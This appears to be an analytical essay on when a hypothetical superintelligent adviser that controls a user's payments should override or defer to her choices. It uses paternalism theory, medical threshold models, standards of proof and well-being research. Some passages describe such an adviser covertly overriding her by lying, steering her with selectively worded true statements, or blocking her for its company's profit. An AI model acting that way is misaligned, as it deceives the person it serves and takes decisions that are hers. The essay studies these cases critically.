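# Overriding or deferring: the unequal costs of a superintelligent adviser's mistakes

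## The two mistakes an adviser can make

A superintelligent adviser is a hypothetical AI system that predicts the consequences of people's choices far better than any human can. It can also act against people's decisions, because it handles their payments, bookings and correspondence. Narrow programs called "robo-advisors" already help people plan their finances. *AI as IA* (2025), a paper on using AI to augment human intellect, treats superintelligent advisers on prudence, meaning decisions about one's own good, as a future possibility. Such an adviser would sometimes forecast that a person is about to choose badly. It could then override the choice or defer to it, and either could be a mistake.

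Suppose a woman of 45 wants to put her savings into a restaurant. She has told the adviser that runs her accounts to transfer the money, but it forecasts that the restaurant will probably fail. The adviser can let the transfer go through or block it.

### Overriding and deferring in practice

An adviser that defers can still show her the forecast, explain the reasons for it, and then make the payment. *SIGMA* (2026), a paper on training language models from a written specification, includes the principle that the model should point out risks the person may not have considered and then respect the choice, because that person must live with the consequences. An adviser that pays without comment also defers, but it helps her less.

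The adviser can override her openly, by refusing the transfer or recalling the money afterwards, or covertly, perhaps by telling her that the landlord has let the premises to someone else. It can also deceive her without lying. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, mentions a husband who swaps his sleeping pills for cough medicine so that his wife cannot harm herself with them. He notes that many lies make an option harder to take without raising its price, and hide the difficulty from the person who faces it.

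Advice can be hard to distinguish from covert override. Patients more readily accept an operation when told that 90% of patients survive it than when told that 10% die, though the information is the same. An adviser that could predict her reaction to every possible wording could steer her using only true sentences. Economists and lawyers call such influences nudges when they change behaviour predictably without forbidding any option or altering the incentives much. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) warns that nudging by large AI systems could turn soft paternalism into "a kind of soft totalitarianism". Dworkin suggests a usable test. A nudge limits autonomy if the person would reject its influence on noticing it, and it would then stop working. A plain warning about the restaurant passes this test, but a wording that works on her only so long as she does not see why the adviser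 picked it fails and counts as an override.

### Four outcomes

The adviser has two options and the restaurant is either good or bad for her, which gives four possible outcomes.

| | The restaurant is good for her | The restaurant is bad for her |
|---|---|---|
| **The adviser defers** and the money goes through | She makes a good choice and lives with the benefit | **Wrongful deference:** she suffers a loss that the adviser could have prevented (cost C_D) |
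| **The adviser overrides** and blocks the money | **Wrongful intervention:** she loses a restaurant that would have made her life better (cost C_I) | She keeps her savings, though someone else has made the decision |

The choice is "good" if her life goes better with the restaurant than it would if she kept the money. Only the outcome matters, so a reckless gamble that succeeds counts as good. For a good choice, C_I is how much worse off she is if the adviser blocks it than if it stands. For a bad choice, C_D is how much worse off she is if it stands than if the adviser successfully blocks it.

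The adviser does not know which column of the table applies. It has only a probability, p, that her choice is a mistake. Suppose that p is 0.8 and the adviser is calibrated, so four in five of the choices it rates at 0.8 are mistakes. Blocking all of these choices wrongs one person in five, while letting them all stand fails the other four. Blocking may still do more harm overall, because the one person may lose far more than the other four combined. The larger C_I is relative to C_D, the higher p must be for an override to do more good than harm on average.

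Wrongly blocking a restaurant is also harder to detect than wrongly allowing one. A failed restaurant leaves creditors and an empty dining room, but one that never opened has no accounts to inspect, so neither the woman nor a regulator can easily find out that the adviser was wrong to block it. Judging an adviser by visible failures therefore tends to make it look too permissive.

### Soft and hard paternalism

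Blocking the transfer for her own good is paternalism. Dworkin calls an act paternalistic when it interferes with a person's liberty or autonomy, without that person's consent, and solely because the interferer believes it will improve her welfare or otherwise promote her good. It is not paternalism if half of the savings belong to her husband and the adviser stops the payment for his sake, because the adviser is then protecting a third party. It is also not paternalism if she told the adviser last year to hold any very large payment for a month, because the delay carries out her own instruction. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, a paper on AI systems that support human flourishing, call this "consented guidance" and contrast it with "technocratic imposition", in which someone else defines or enforces the person's goals.

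John Stuart Mill held in 1859 that a person's own good is never a sufficient reason to compel him. Dworkin's earlier essay, also titled *Paternalism*, examines this claim. In Mill's best-known example, which complicates the claim, a man is about to walk across a damaged bridge, and nobody can warn him because he speaks only Japanese. Soft paternalism permits a bystander to hold him back long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage. If he knows and wants to cross anyway, the bystander must let him go. Hard paternalism says that stopping him may sometimes be right even then.

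In the restaurant case, a soft paternalist would let the adviser hold the transfer while it checks that she has read the lease, that nobody is pressing her for the money, and that she did not give the instruction at two in the morning after a quarrel at work. The adviser would then send the money once she has answered. A hard paternalist could let the adviser keep holding the transfer even after that.

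The philosopher Joel Feinberg, the leading modern opponent of hard paternalism, held that a choice must be "voluntary enough", meaning sufficiently informed and free, and that the bar rises with the size and irreversibility of the harm. The bar is higher for a choice that risks someone's life savings than for one that risks the price of a dinner. Arneson's *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* lists what can put a choice below the bar: coercion, a mistake about a relevant fact, an emotional state unfit for clear thought, bad reasoning, or too little consideration.

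Future regret is not on that list. Arneson gives the case of young adults who choose to smoke, knowing that older people tend to regret having started. On Feinberg's view their choice stands, because the present self has authority over the future one. A superintelligent adviser would be good at predicting whether a young smoker will be sorry at 50, but a prediction of regret alone would give a soft paternalist no ground to intervene.

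The bridge example also depends on a language barrier that such an adviser would not face. The adviser can tell her what it expects, but she may not believe it. If disbelief counts as a mistake about a relevant fact, soft paternalism allows an override whenever she disagrees with a better forecaster, and hardly any override would count as hard paternalism. It seems more sensible to call her informed once she has heard the forecast, with reasons that she can follow and check. The adviser must then sometimes let her do what it expects to ruin her. *Hard and Soft Paternalism* (2018) considers several alternatives to Feinberg's way of distinguishing hard from soft paternalism, and concludes that most antipaternalist views depend on the distinction.

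Arneson himself thinks the case against hard paternalism fails. Infringements of a right come in degrees. A seat-belt law and a theocracy that dictates every choice in life are both paternalistic, but the seat-belt law is a far smaller infringement. He calls it "fanaticism" to insist on the right when the good at stake for the person is enormous and the interference is slight. His argument is against an absolute ban, and it is compatible with a strong presumption against overriding.

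*Paternalism after behavioral economics* (Sunstein, 2026) describes three camps that disagree about what follows from the evidence of human irrationality. Coercive paternalists think it supports mandates and bans, libertarian paternalists prefer warnings, reminders and automatic enrolment, and antipaternalists resist both conclusions.

### What makes the restaurant a mistake

"Good for her" refers to what philosophers call "welfare" or "well-being", which is how well a life goes for the person who lives it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* separates this from moral goodness. Giving money away may be morally good, but whether it is also good for the giver is a separate question. Derek Parfit divided theories of well-being into three kinds, a division that *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* calls standard, though it argues for a broader classification. Hedonistic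 theories measure well-being by happiness, usually understood as the balance of pleasure over pain. Desire-fulfilment theories measure it by how far the person gets what she wants or, in the informed version, what she would want if she knew the relevant facts. Objective list theories hold that some things, such as friendship, achievement and knowledge, are good for a person whether or not she wants or enjoys them.

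Suppose the adviser's forecast is certain in every detail. The restaurant will stay open for four years, then close with her savings gone. She will work seventy hours a week and sleep badly. She will also cook food she is proud of, make two lasting friends in the kitchen and learn to run a business. If the adviser blocks the transfer, she will stay in a comfortable, slightly dull office job.

On Jeremy Bentham's simple hedonism, which counts only the duration and intensity of pleasures and pains, the restaurant is probably a mistake, because four anxious years and a poorer old age outweigh the good evenings. On an informed-desire theory, the answer depends on what she wants. She chooses well if she wants to have run a place of her own and would still want it knowing how it ends, but badly if she wants a business to leave to her daughter. An objective list that gives weight to achievement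 and friendship might favour the restaurant even if she comes to hate it, while a list that gives more weight to health and security would not.

The disagreement can remain even if the adviser predicts perfectly. If it gives 40% credence to simple hedonism and 60% to theories on which she chooses well, then p is 0.4 even when it knows every fact about the next four years. Dworkin's distinction between weak and strong paternalism responds to the same problem. A weak paternalist corrects only mistakes about means. He would restrain a man who jumps from a window because he expects to float, but not one who jumps because he values spontaneity. A strong paternalist is willing to correct ends too. An adviser that blocks the restaurant on hedonist grounds, when she has said that pleasure is not the point, is a strong paternalist, however accurate its forecast.

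Laukkonen and colleagues add a fourth family of theories, which hold that a good life consists in exercising virtues and human capacities. They decline to choose among the four and argue that a system meant to support flourishing should balance them all. This is reasonable for an adviser that only talks, since it can lay out the considerations and let her weigh them, but an adviser that has to pay or block must rank them.

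### The question in AI research

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, made deference to humans a research problem in its own right. They define it as an AI system leaving certain decisions to humans, possibly even when it better understands what is right or what those humans will later prefer. They compare this to a doctor who is confident that a bedridden but alert patient should have an anaesthetic to help him sleep. The law requires her to ask him, though she expects him to refuse, and if he does, she must accept that rather than slip the drug in with his other medicines. One reason to build the same habit into AI systems is that a system that seeks human correction is easier to keep correctable as it changes.

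According to the same passage, too much deference "could lead to catastrophic errors". If a system that manages a city's electricity grid obeyed one person's decision to shut the grid down, many people could suffer or die. This is a sound objection to unlimited deference, but the person at the grid is deciding for a whole city, while the patient who refuses a drug is deciding for himself. Stopping the shutdown would therefore not be paternalism. A harder case, between these two, is someone whose choice could cause very great harm, but only to herself.

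Laukkonen and colleagues (2026) ask when an AI system may, for the sake of a user's longer-term flourishing, constrain, redirect or resist what she says she wants, and who has the standing to define flourishing. They leave both questions open and say that neither has a purely technical answer. But their model of good advice is a lawyer or doctor who leaves the final decision to the client or patient.

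Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose that companies offer an optional chatbot mode that aims at users' long-term well-being. In this mode the assistant may push back, but it must base its objection on the user's stated goals or on evidence, and it gives way if the user insists. They reply to the charge of paternalism that the user chooses the mode and can leave it, though they grant that defaults and labels also steer people. Their comparisons are inconsistent, however, because the therapist and the mentor they cite as models only voice disagreement, while the parent who refuses a child sweets overrides the child.

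In *Liberal AI*, Sunstein (2026) also leaves the choice with the person. He describes AI "Choice Engines" that would make up for missing information and for biases that harm people's future selves. He warns that self-interested operators could use the same engines to exploit those biases.

No present AI system is a superintelligent adviser, but current chatbots face a small version of the same problem. *Adaptive Capitulation* (2026), on how language models respond to vulnerable users, observes that doing what a distressed person asks may enable harm, and that overriding the request undermines autonomy and trust. Chatbots' advice also falls well short of what a superintelligent adviser would give. Anderson and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Luettgau and colleagues in which people readily followed personal advice from AI and their well-being did not improve. Evidence on when to override therefore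 has to come from mathematical models of the decision, from institutions such as hospitals and pension systems where humans already override one another, and from current chatbots.

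## How unequal costs decide when to override

A simple model of the adviser's decision compares the expected costs of overriding and deferring. An action's expected cost is the size of the loss it might cause times the probability of that loss.

### The threshold

If the adviser defers, the woman loses out only if the restaurant is a mistake. That has probability p and costs her C_D, so the expected cost of deferring is p × C_D. If the adviser overrides, she loses out only if the restaurant would have been good for her. That has probability 1 − p, so the expected cost of overriding is (1 − p) × C_I. Overriding has the higher expected welfare when

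p × C_D > (1 − p) × C_I.

The right-hand side equals C_I − p × C_I. Adding p × C_I to both sides gives p × (C_I + C_D) > C_I, and dividing by C_I + C_D gives

p > C_I / (C_I + C_D).

The fraction on the right is the threshold, p*. Above it the adviser does better on average by overriding, and below it by deferring.

Suppose she loses 60 units of welfare if the adviser blocks a good restaurant and 40 if it allows a bad one. Then p* is 60/100, or 0.6. The adviser puts p at 0.8, so it should block the transfer. Counting cases gives the same answer. Of 100 women with this forecast, 80 are making a mistake and 20 are not. Blocking all of them leads to a total loss of 20 × 60 = 1,200 units, while letting all of them go ahead leads to a loss of 80 × 40 = 3,200.

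If the two costs were equal, p* would be 0.5, and the adviser would act on whichever outcome was more likely. If wrongly blocking cost 90 units and wrongly allowing cost 10, p* would be 0.9. The restaurant's prospects would be the same, but the forecast of 0.8 would now be below p*, so the money should go through. Blocking all 100 women would cost 1,800 units, while allowing them all would cost 800.

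### Treating a patient before the diagnosis is certain

Doctors use the same rule. In an example from *How do physicians decide to treat*, a doctor who sees a patient with a sore throat may have to decide on antibiotics before she knows whether streptococcal bacteria are the cause. The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer worked out how probable the disease must be before treatment is the better choice. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) describes the model, which assigns a value to each of four outcomes: a sick patient treated or untreated, and a healthy patient treated or untreated. The net benefit, B, is how much better a sick patient does with treatment than without it, and the net harm, H, is how much worse a healthy patient does with treatment. The threshold probability of disease is 1 / (1 + B/H), which equals H / (H + B). Replacing H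 with C_I and B with C_D gives the adviser's formula.

The threshold for treatment varies greatly between diseases. According to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, doctors may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, because it kills quickly, but they want to be nearly certain before starting chemotherapy for a suspicious lung lesion.

The formula assumes that the probability of the disease and the value of the outcomes are independent, but Djulbegovic and colleagues warn that sometimes they are not. Doctors diagnose a recurrent blood clot only once a new clot appears, and the new clot is also the harm that treatment is meant to prevent, so a careless analyst counts it twice. Djulbegovic and colleagues instead take the underlying condition as certain and ask how high the risk of a new clot must be to justify treatment. An adviser could easily make the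 same kind of error. C_D has to mean the loss if the restaurant is a mistake. If the adviser reduces that loss from 40 units to 32 because there is a 20% chance that the restaurant is good for her, it has already allowed for p, and using 32 in the formula wrongly raises the threshold from 0.6 to 0.65.

A doctor can also order a test. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer derived two thresholds for the probability of disease when a test is available. Below the "testing" threshold the doctor should withhold treatment, above the "test-treatment" threshold she should treat at once, and in between she should test and act on the result.

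The adviser's equivalent of a test might be to ask the woman what she wants from the restaurant. Suppose this conversation would settle the matter, and its time and annoyance would count as a loss of 2 units for her. Talking is better than deferring when 40p is more than 2, which means p above 0.05. It is better than blocking when 60 × (1 − p) is more than 2, which means p below about 0.97. The adviser should therefore talk to her first at almost any p. The range would be narrower if the conversation settled less or burdened her more.

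### Standards of proof

Courts also have to act on uncertain facts, and a standard of proof sets how sure they must be. *In re Winship* (1970) concerned a 12-year-old boy who was accused of taking $112 from a woman's pocketbook and faced up to six years' confinement. The New York judge thought it more likely than not that he had taken the money, but acknowledged that the evidence might not prove it beyond a reasonable doubt. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the judge had to apply the stricter standard.

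Justice Harlan, who agreed with the result, explained it by how bad each kind of error is. A lower standard frees fewer guilty people and convicts more innocent ones, so the choice of standard should reflect the "comparative social disutility" of the two mistakes. When two private parties dispute a sum of money, a mistake in favour of either is about equally bad. The court therefore asks only which account is more probable, a standard that lawyers call the preponderance of the evidence. The usual reading is a probability above 0.5, which is what the formula gives when the two mistakes are equally bad, though *Reconceptualizing the Burden of Proof* argues that the standard is better understood as a ratio of probabilities. Convicting an innocent person is far worse than acquitting a guilty one, so a criminal court needs much stronger proof.

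William Blackstone wrote in 1769 that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Among other English jurists, John Fortescue preferred twenty to one and Matthew Hale five to one (Pi, Parisi and Luppi, 2019, *Quantifying Reasonable Doubt*). If these are ratios of cost, the formula gives a threshold of 0.83 for Hale, 0.91 for Blackstone and 0.95 for Fortescue. Jack Weinstein, an American judge, made the same kind of conversion and put Blackstone's standard at "somewhat more than 90%". Pi and colleagues want courts to give juries such a figure. At present judges quote Blackstone freely but refuse to say what probability "reasonable doubt" means, and surveys show that interpretations of the phrase vary widely among both lawyers and laypeople.

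However, Blackstone's sentence compares the number of mistakes, and the formula needs their costs. Michael DeKay, in *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof* (1996), shows that a threshold of 91% need not produce ten wrongful acquittals for each wrongful conviction. It can produce any ratio, depending on how many defendants are guilty and how well juries tell them apart from the innocent. Suppose that 100 people want to open restaurants and the adviser rightly gives each a 95% chance of being mistaken. With a threshold of 91%, it blocks all 100, wronging five people by intervening and none by deferring. An auditor who only counted these errors would think the adviser had reversed Blackstone's priorities, although it had followed them exactly.

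*The Consequences of Error in Criminal Justice* (2015) traces the prominence of Blackstone's ratio largely to a time when death was the only penalty for many crimes, and finds no compelling justification for the ratio today. In the formula's terms, C_I was very large when courts hanged the people they wrongly convicted, and the ratio stayed in use after the penalties changed.

The legal case closest to paternalism is *Addington v. Texas* (1979). Frank Addington's mother asked a Texas court to commit him to a mental hospital indefinitely. He conceded that he was mentally ill but denied being dangerous. The state could confine him for his own protection or for other people's, so only part of its case was paternalistic. The U.S. Supreme Court held that a preponderance of the evidence was too low a standard of proof. Under that standard the two sides share the risk of error about equally, which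 the Court thought unfair because a mistake would harm the person far more than the state.

The Court also refused to require proof beyond a reasonable doubt. Doctors, family and friends would have continuing opportunities to correct a wrongful commitment, which makes C_I smaller than it is for a wrongful conviction. Wrongful release does more harm to the person concerned than wrongful acquittal, because someone with an untreated, debilitating illness is "neither wholly at liberty nor free of stigma". That makes C_D larger. The Court chose an intermediate standard, "clear and convincing" evidence. *Clear but Unconvincing* argues that the Court should have required proof beyond a reasonable doubt, and that the lower standard harms patients' health as well as their liberty.

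The Court also argued, less convincingly, that psychiatric diagnosis is so uncertain that the state might never be able to prove its case beyond a reasonable doubt. But p* depends only on the two costs. If wrongful commitment were 19 times worse than wrongful release, the threshold would be 0.95, and psychiatrists who could never be 95% sure should never commit anyone. The Court's worry makes sense only as a claim that leaving so many ill people untreated would be too bad for the ratio to be anywhere near 19. Similarly, an adviser's poor forecasts don't justify a lower threshold for overriding.

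### Policies that cover everyone

Governments override people by the million. Camerer, Issacharoff and colleagues (2003), in *Regulation for Conservatives*, proposed a test for paternalistic policies. A policy is worthwhile if

pB − (1 − p)C − I + ΔΠ > 0.

Here p is the share of people who would choose badly without the policy, and B is the benefit to each of them. C is the cost to each person who would have chosen well anyway, I is the cost of putting the policy into effect, and ΔΠ is the change in firms' profits, which may be negative. If I and ΔΠ are both zero, the test becomes pB > (1 − p)C. This is the adviser's rule with B in place of C_D and C in place of C_I, except that p is now a share of a population. An adviser can make a separate forecast for each person and leave alone most of those who would choose well, whereas a law has to treat everyone alike.

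Camerer and colleagues use the inequality to argue for what they call asymmetric paternalism, policies that greatly help people who make mistakes and cost other people little or nothing. An example is a three-day right to cancel a purchase from a door-to-door salesman. Suppose it saves each rash buyer 200 units and costs each careful buyer 1, while administration costs 2 per buyer and sellers lose 3. If p is the share of buyers who are rash, the policy passes when 200p − (1 − p) − 2 − 3 is above zero, which means p must be above about 3%. A legislator therefore does not need to know whether 10% or 60% of buyers are rash. If C, the cost to each careful buyer, were zero, and the policy cost nothing to run and did not reduce profits, it would pass with any share of rash buyers above zero.

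An adviser could do something similar by asking the woman to confirm the transfer on Monday. The delay does her almost no harm if the landlord will wait. If he has another tenant ready to sign on Friday, she loses the restaurant by waiting, and C is then as large as C_I.

The profit term is reasonable in public policy, because the owners and workers of firms are people too, but it is dangerous in an adviser. Suppose p is 0.5 and the costs are 60 and 40, so that blocking the transfer leaves her 10 units worse off on average. If the company that runs the adviser earns 15 units in fees by keeping her savings in its accounts, the total is plus 5 and the block passes the test. The block also stops being paternalism in Dworkin's sense, since the adviser no longer acts solely for her good.

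### What the rule takes for granted

The rule puts both costs on one scale, but that scale does not need a true zero, because C_I and C_D are both differences between outcomes. Ratios of differences make sense without one. A rise of 20°C is twice a rise of 10°C, even though 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C. DeKay insists on differences of this kind for verdicts too. The two costs do need a common unit, and it is not obvious what unit could measure both lost savings and a lost chance to run a kitchen. An adviser may be able to say only that losing a good restaurant is between one and four times as bad as being stuck with a bad one. Then p* lies between 0.5 and 0.8. The adviser can confidently defer when p is below 0.5 and override when p is above 0.8, but between those values the formula does not determine which it should do.

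Some lawyers object to setting a burden of proof by weighing the harms of mistakes. The blog Quantitative Jurisprudence quotes a scholar named Findlay, who holds that even exact weights would not justify this, because the burden rests on something more fundamental. Someone who thinks the same about a person's right to spend her own money will not accept a threshold for overriding her that is calculated from harms, however well the adviser measures them.

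Costs may also change with the evidence. Blocking a plan that looked sensible may wrong the woman more than blocking one that looked reckless, in which case C_I falls as p rises. The legal scholar Laurence Tribe argued that a similar effect in criminal trials could produce more than one threshold. DeKay replied that if each cost changes linearly with p, the net gain from overriding is quadratic in p. It is negative at p = 0, where the only possible mistake is to block a good choice, and positive at p = 1. A parabola can cross zero only once between two such points, so there is still a single threshold.

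Someone has to set the costs, and in medicine it can be the patient. Djulbegovic and colleagues multiply the harm of treatment by a number that expresses how bad the patient considers it relative to the harm of the disease. Suppose a drug causes serious bleeding in 2% of the people who take it and, among those with the disease, reduces the rate of dangerous clots from 20% to 10%. If a patient thinks a bleed and a clot are equally bad, the doctor should treat when the probability of disease is above 2/10, or 0.2. If a patient thinks a bleed is twice as bad, the threshold is 0.4. When the same evidence puts both patients' probability of disease between 0.2 and 0.4, the doctor should give the drug to the first but not the second.

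In law, legislatures and higher courts set the standard of proof in advance. The Supreme Court said in *Santosky v. Kramer* (1982), which DeKay quotes, that it had never approved setting the standard case by case. An adviser needs a similar restraint, because if it chose the costs of mistakes anew for each case, it could always justify the decision it already favoured.

The woman herself is the obvious person to set the costs for the restaurant. If she set them last year and agreed that the adviser would act on them, blocking the investment only carries out her own instruction. But she may have told the adviser never to block anything, which amounts to a threshold of 1. If the adviser replaces her figures with its own, it overrides her judgement about what matters in her life as well as her choice of investment, and it needs to justify both.

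### Rare disasters

C_I is an average over all the ways blocking a good choice could turn out. Most women who lost a good restaurant this way would be disappointed and then find other work. A very few might fall into a permanent depression. Suppose the cost in the ordinary case is 60 units and C_D stays at 40.

| Disasters among wrongful blocks | Average C_I | p* |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 0.60 |
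| 1 in 1,000, each costing 10,000 | 70 | 0.64 |
| 1 in 100, each costing 10,000 | 159 | 0.80 |
| 1 in 1,000, each costing 100,000 | 160 | 0.80 |
| 1 in 100, each costing 100,000 | 1,059 | 0.96 |

A disaster that happens to 1 woman in every 1,000 can raise the threshold from 0.6 to 0.8, so a forecast of 0.8 becomes a borderline case. Experience is a poor guide to such risks. If an adviser estimated C_I from 300 known wrongful blocks, and the true rate of disasters was 1 in 1,000, there is a 74% chance that its sample would contain no disasters.

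The same reasoning applies to C_D, the cost of wrongly deferring, because a failed restaurant may occasionally leave someone homeless or suicidal. If 1 bad investment in 100 costs 10,000 units and wrongful blocks never lead to disaster, C_D averages about 140 and the threshold for overriding falls to 0.3. If both kinds of error carry that risk, the threshold is 0.53. Anyone who cites the worst outcome of overriding as a reason to raise the threshold should therefore also consider the worst outcome of deferring.

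### High bars, low bars and bans

The threshold for overriding stays below 1 even when blocking a good choice is much worse than allowing a bad one. If it is 999 times worse, the threshold is 0.999, so an adviser that is 99.95% sure the choice is bad should still override. Unequal costs alone therefore can't rule out overriding unless C_I, the cost of blocking a good choice, is infinite.

The formula produces a ban on overriding if the override leaves her worse off even when her choice is bad. DeKay's legal equivalent is a penalty too severe even for the guilty, which a jury should refuse to impose however sure it is of guilt. In the restaurant case, this would happen if being overridden harmed her more than keeping the savings benefited her. C_D would then be negative, and even a certain forecast could not justify the block.

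The costs can also favour intervention. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* gives example costs for four medical outcomes: 95 for an undetected disease, 15 for a treated one, 5 for an unneeded intervention and 0 for correctly leaving a healthy person alone. Intervening lowers the cost by 80 if the patient is sick and raises it by 5 if the patient is healthy, so the risk threshold for intervening is 5/85, about 6%. Most people treated at that level of risk are healthy, but treating them is still right on these figures.

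Suppose the adviser has no doubts about the restaurant but sees a 10% chance that the man who calls himself the landlord is a swindler. Holding the money while the adviser checks would delay her by a few days if he is honest, but she would lose everything if he is a swindler and the money goes through. If those harms are rated 5 and 80, the adviser should hold the transfer, even though nine such landlords in ten are honest.

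## What is lost when help is withheld

The 40 units that the woman loses on a bad restaurant are invented. Real values of C_D, the cost of letting a bad choice stand, range from the price of an unused gym membership to most of a person's life. In *The Storrs Lectures*, Sunstein (2013) argues that people choose against their own interests even when the stakes are high, and he gives smoking as an example of putting too much weight on the short term. If a girl starts smoking at 18 and dies of lung cancer at 55, letting her start may have shortened her life by thirty years.

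Deaths like this are among the worst losses. It is much harder to tell whether people choose badly in ordinary decisions about jobs, partners and homes, because nobody sees how the other option would have turned out.

### Evidence that people choose badly

Levitt (2020), in *Heads or Tails*, avoided this problem by inviting undecided people to toss a virtual coin on his website. Heads usually meant making a change, and tails meant leaving things as they were. In about a year he collected 22,511 usable tosses, including 2,186 about quitting a job, 1,686 about ending a relationship and 893 about starting a business. He surveyed the participants after two months and after six. On important decisions, those who got heads were about 11 percentage points more likely to have made the change.

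Chance alone decided who got heads, so any difference in happiness between the two groups should come from those extra changes. Levitt divides the difference in happiness by the difference in the share of people who changed. His six-month figures for important decisions imply a happiness gap of about 0.241 points on a ten-point scale. Dividing that by 0.112, the difference in the share who changed, gives an average gain of 2.15 points for people who changed because of the coin. The standard error is 0.65, so the plausible range is roughly 0.9 to 3.4 points. At two months the estimate was only 0.55, too small to distinguish from zero.

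People who are torn between two options should, on average, be about equally happy with either. The people Levitt studied were happier if they made a change, and he concludes that people may be too cautious about major changes.

A gain of two points is very large, and there are reasons to doubt its size. Dividing by 0.112 magnifies any error in the happiness gap about ninefold. The participants tended to be young, male and highly educated, and many followed Levitt's work. He also surveyed some of their friends, but the estimates from the friends' ratings were too imprecise to confirm or refute the effect. In the working-paper version, Levitt (2016) calls the results "merely suggestive". For people thinking of starting a business, the six-month estimate is 5.26 points with a standard error of 5.71. The 95% confidence interval is wider than the whole happiness scale, so the estimate is no help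 in judging the restaurant case.

Even if the overall result is right, it gives an adviser little reason to block the transfer. Levitt found that hesitant people erred by staying put, so an adviser acting on his result would push them towards change. His participants had also asked for the coin toss and were free to ignore it. The estimate covers only those undecided enough to let a coin sway them, whereas an override targets someone who has made up her mind. The study suggests that hesitant people gain from change on average, but because the coin toss was random, it does not test whether a better-informed outsider could pick out the ones who would.

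A different approach is to ask people whether they would choose what they expect to make them happiest. In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) put hypothetical choices to 2,699 people: patients in a Denver waiting room, Cornell students and a national telephone sample. One choice was between an $80,000 job that allows seven and a half hours' sleep and a $140,000 job with unusual hours that allows only six. Across all the choices, people said they would choose the option they expected to make them happier 83% of the time.

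The mismatches mostly ran in one direction. In Denver, 12% of patients would take the better-paid job while expecting to be happier in the other, and only 1% would do the reverse. Among students who expected a difference in happiness between following their interests and pursuing a more practical career, 35% would choose the practical career despite expecting to be less happy, and 3% would do the reverse. In all seven scenarios that set money against something else, the mismatches more often favoured money. As a check, Benjamin and colleagues offered students an apple or an orange, where little except enjoyment should matter, and only 5% gave mismatched answers.

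Whether the mismatches are mistakes depends on what makes a life go well. Under simple hedonism, they are. But Benjamin and colleagues found that a sense of purpose, control over one's life, family happiness and social status all helped explain the students' choices. A student who accepts a duller career to support her parents may know exactly what she is giving up. The study measured hypothetical choices and predicted happiness, so it doesn't show how anyone's life went. These people already expected one option to make them happier and would still choose the other, so an adviser who overrode them for the sake of their happiness would be correcting their ends as well as their means.

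People's predictions about their own feelings are more clearly mistaken. The Happier Lives Institute's research review, *Affective forecasting*, reports that people are very good at telling whether an event will make them feel better or worse, but overestimate how strongly they will feel. Psychologists call this the impact bias. Levine and colleagues argued in 2012 that people mainly overestimate how long a feeling will last, and that earlier work had exaggerated their errors about its initial strength. *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013) replied that Levine's team had left out many contrary studies and miscoded some of those it included. The dispute is mostly about initial strength, and duration matters more for a decision whose effects last for years.

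The bias also appears after major life events. *(Mis-)Predicted Subjective Well-Being Following Life Events* (Stutzer and Odermatt, 2017) used surveys that followed the same people over time. In the first interview after a major event, people forecast how satisfied they would be with life in five years, and the paper compared this forecast with their rating five years later. It found systematic errors. After widowhood, unemployment, disability and marriage, the errors arose at least partly because people had not foreseen how much they would adapt.

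According to *Happiness research* (2019), a University of Basel press release on the study, people tend to adapt easily to material goods but less easily to social circumstances. Mistakes are therefore most likely when a choice trades one area of life against another. The woman with the restaurant is making this kind of trade by giving up savings for seventy-hour weeks and new friends in the kitchen.

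An adviser with records of thousands of failed restaurants and their owners' later lives might well predict her feelings better than she can. But Stutzer and Odermatt compared people's forecasts only with those same people's later ratings, so their study cannot show that someone else would have predicted better. An outsider who imagines bankruptcy as a lasting misery makes the same error as the person facing it. Adaptation also reduces both costs. If she would recover from a failed restaurant within five years, she would probably recover from being stopped from opening one. If both costs fall by half, the threshold for overriding stays the same. C_D stays large relative to C_I mainly when the bad choice does lasting harm and blocking it does not.

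### Losses that nobody can point to

Levitt's experiment also shows that a real loss can have no identifiable victim. Of every 100 people who got tails on an important decision, about 11 stayed put but would have made the change if they had got heads. He estimates that those 11 ended up, on average, more than two points less happy than if they had made the change. Nobody, including them, knows which 11 they were. Each kept the same job or partner, and nothing happened that anyone could trace to the coin.

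An adviser that defers to hesitant people causes similar losses. If it overrides someone and leaves her worse off, she can identify when it happened. If it defers, the people it would have helped show up only as a difference between averages, and only if someone has run an experiment to measure it. People respond weakly to harm in this form. The economist Thomas Schelling observed in 1968 that donors will send money for one six-year-old girl's operation, but few are moved when worse hospitals cause a slight rise in preventable deaths.

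When someone makes a mistake by doing something, such as opening a restaurant, the failure is easy to see, but people may not blame the adviser for it. Suppose the adviser blocks 100 women from opening restaurants, 80 of whom were making a mistake. All 100 know that it blocked them, and even the 80 may complain. If it lets all 100 go ahead, the 80 who lose their savings are more likely to blame the landlord, the economy or themselves. A company that judges its adviser by complaints will therefore make it too deferential.

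Current chatbots learn from a similarly partial record. In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) argue that developers rely heavily on users' immediate ratings, which reflect comfort and convenience but miss harms that build up slowly. They cite a year-long study of cancer specialists in which AI first made the doctors more productive, then gradually eroded their expertise. A user's rating today cannot reflect what she will have forgotten by next year. They want developers to aim for long-term well-being instead. That would reveal some of the hidden part of C_D, though someone would still have to decide what counts as a loss.

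### Drugs that should have been approved

Drug regulators face the same gap in the evidence. When an agency approves a harmful drug, the injured patients can be identified and can hire lawyers. Patients who die because the agency rejected a drug that works are harder to identify, since their death certificates list only the disease they already had.

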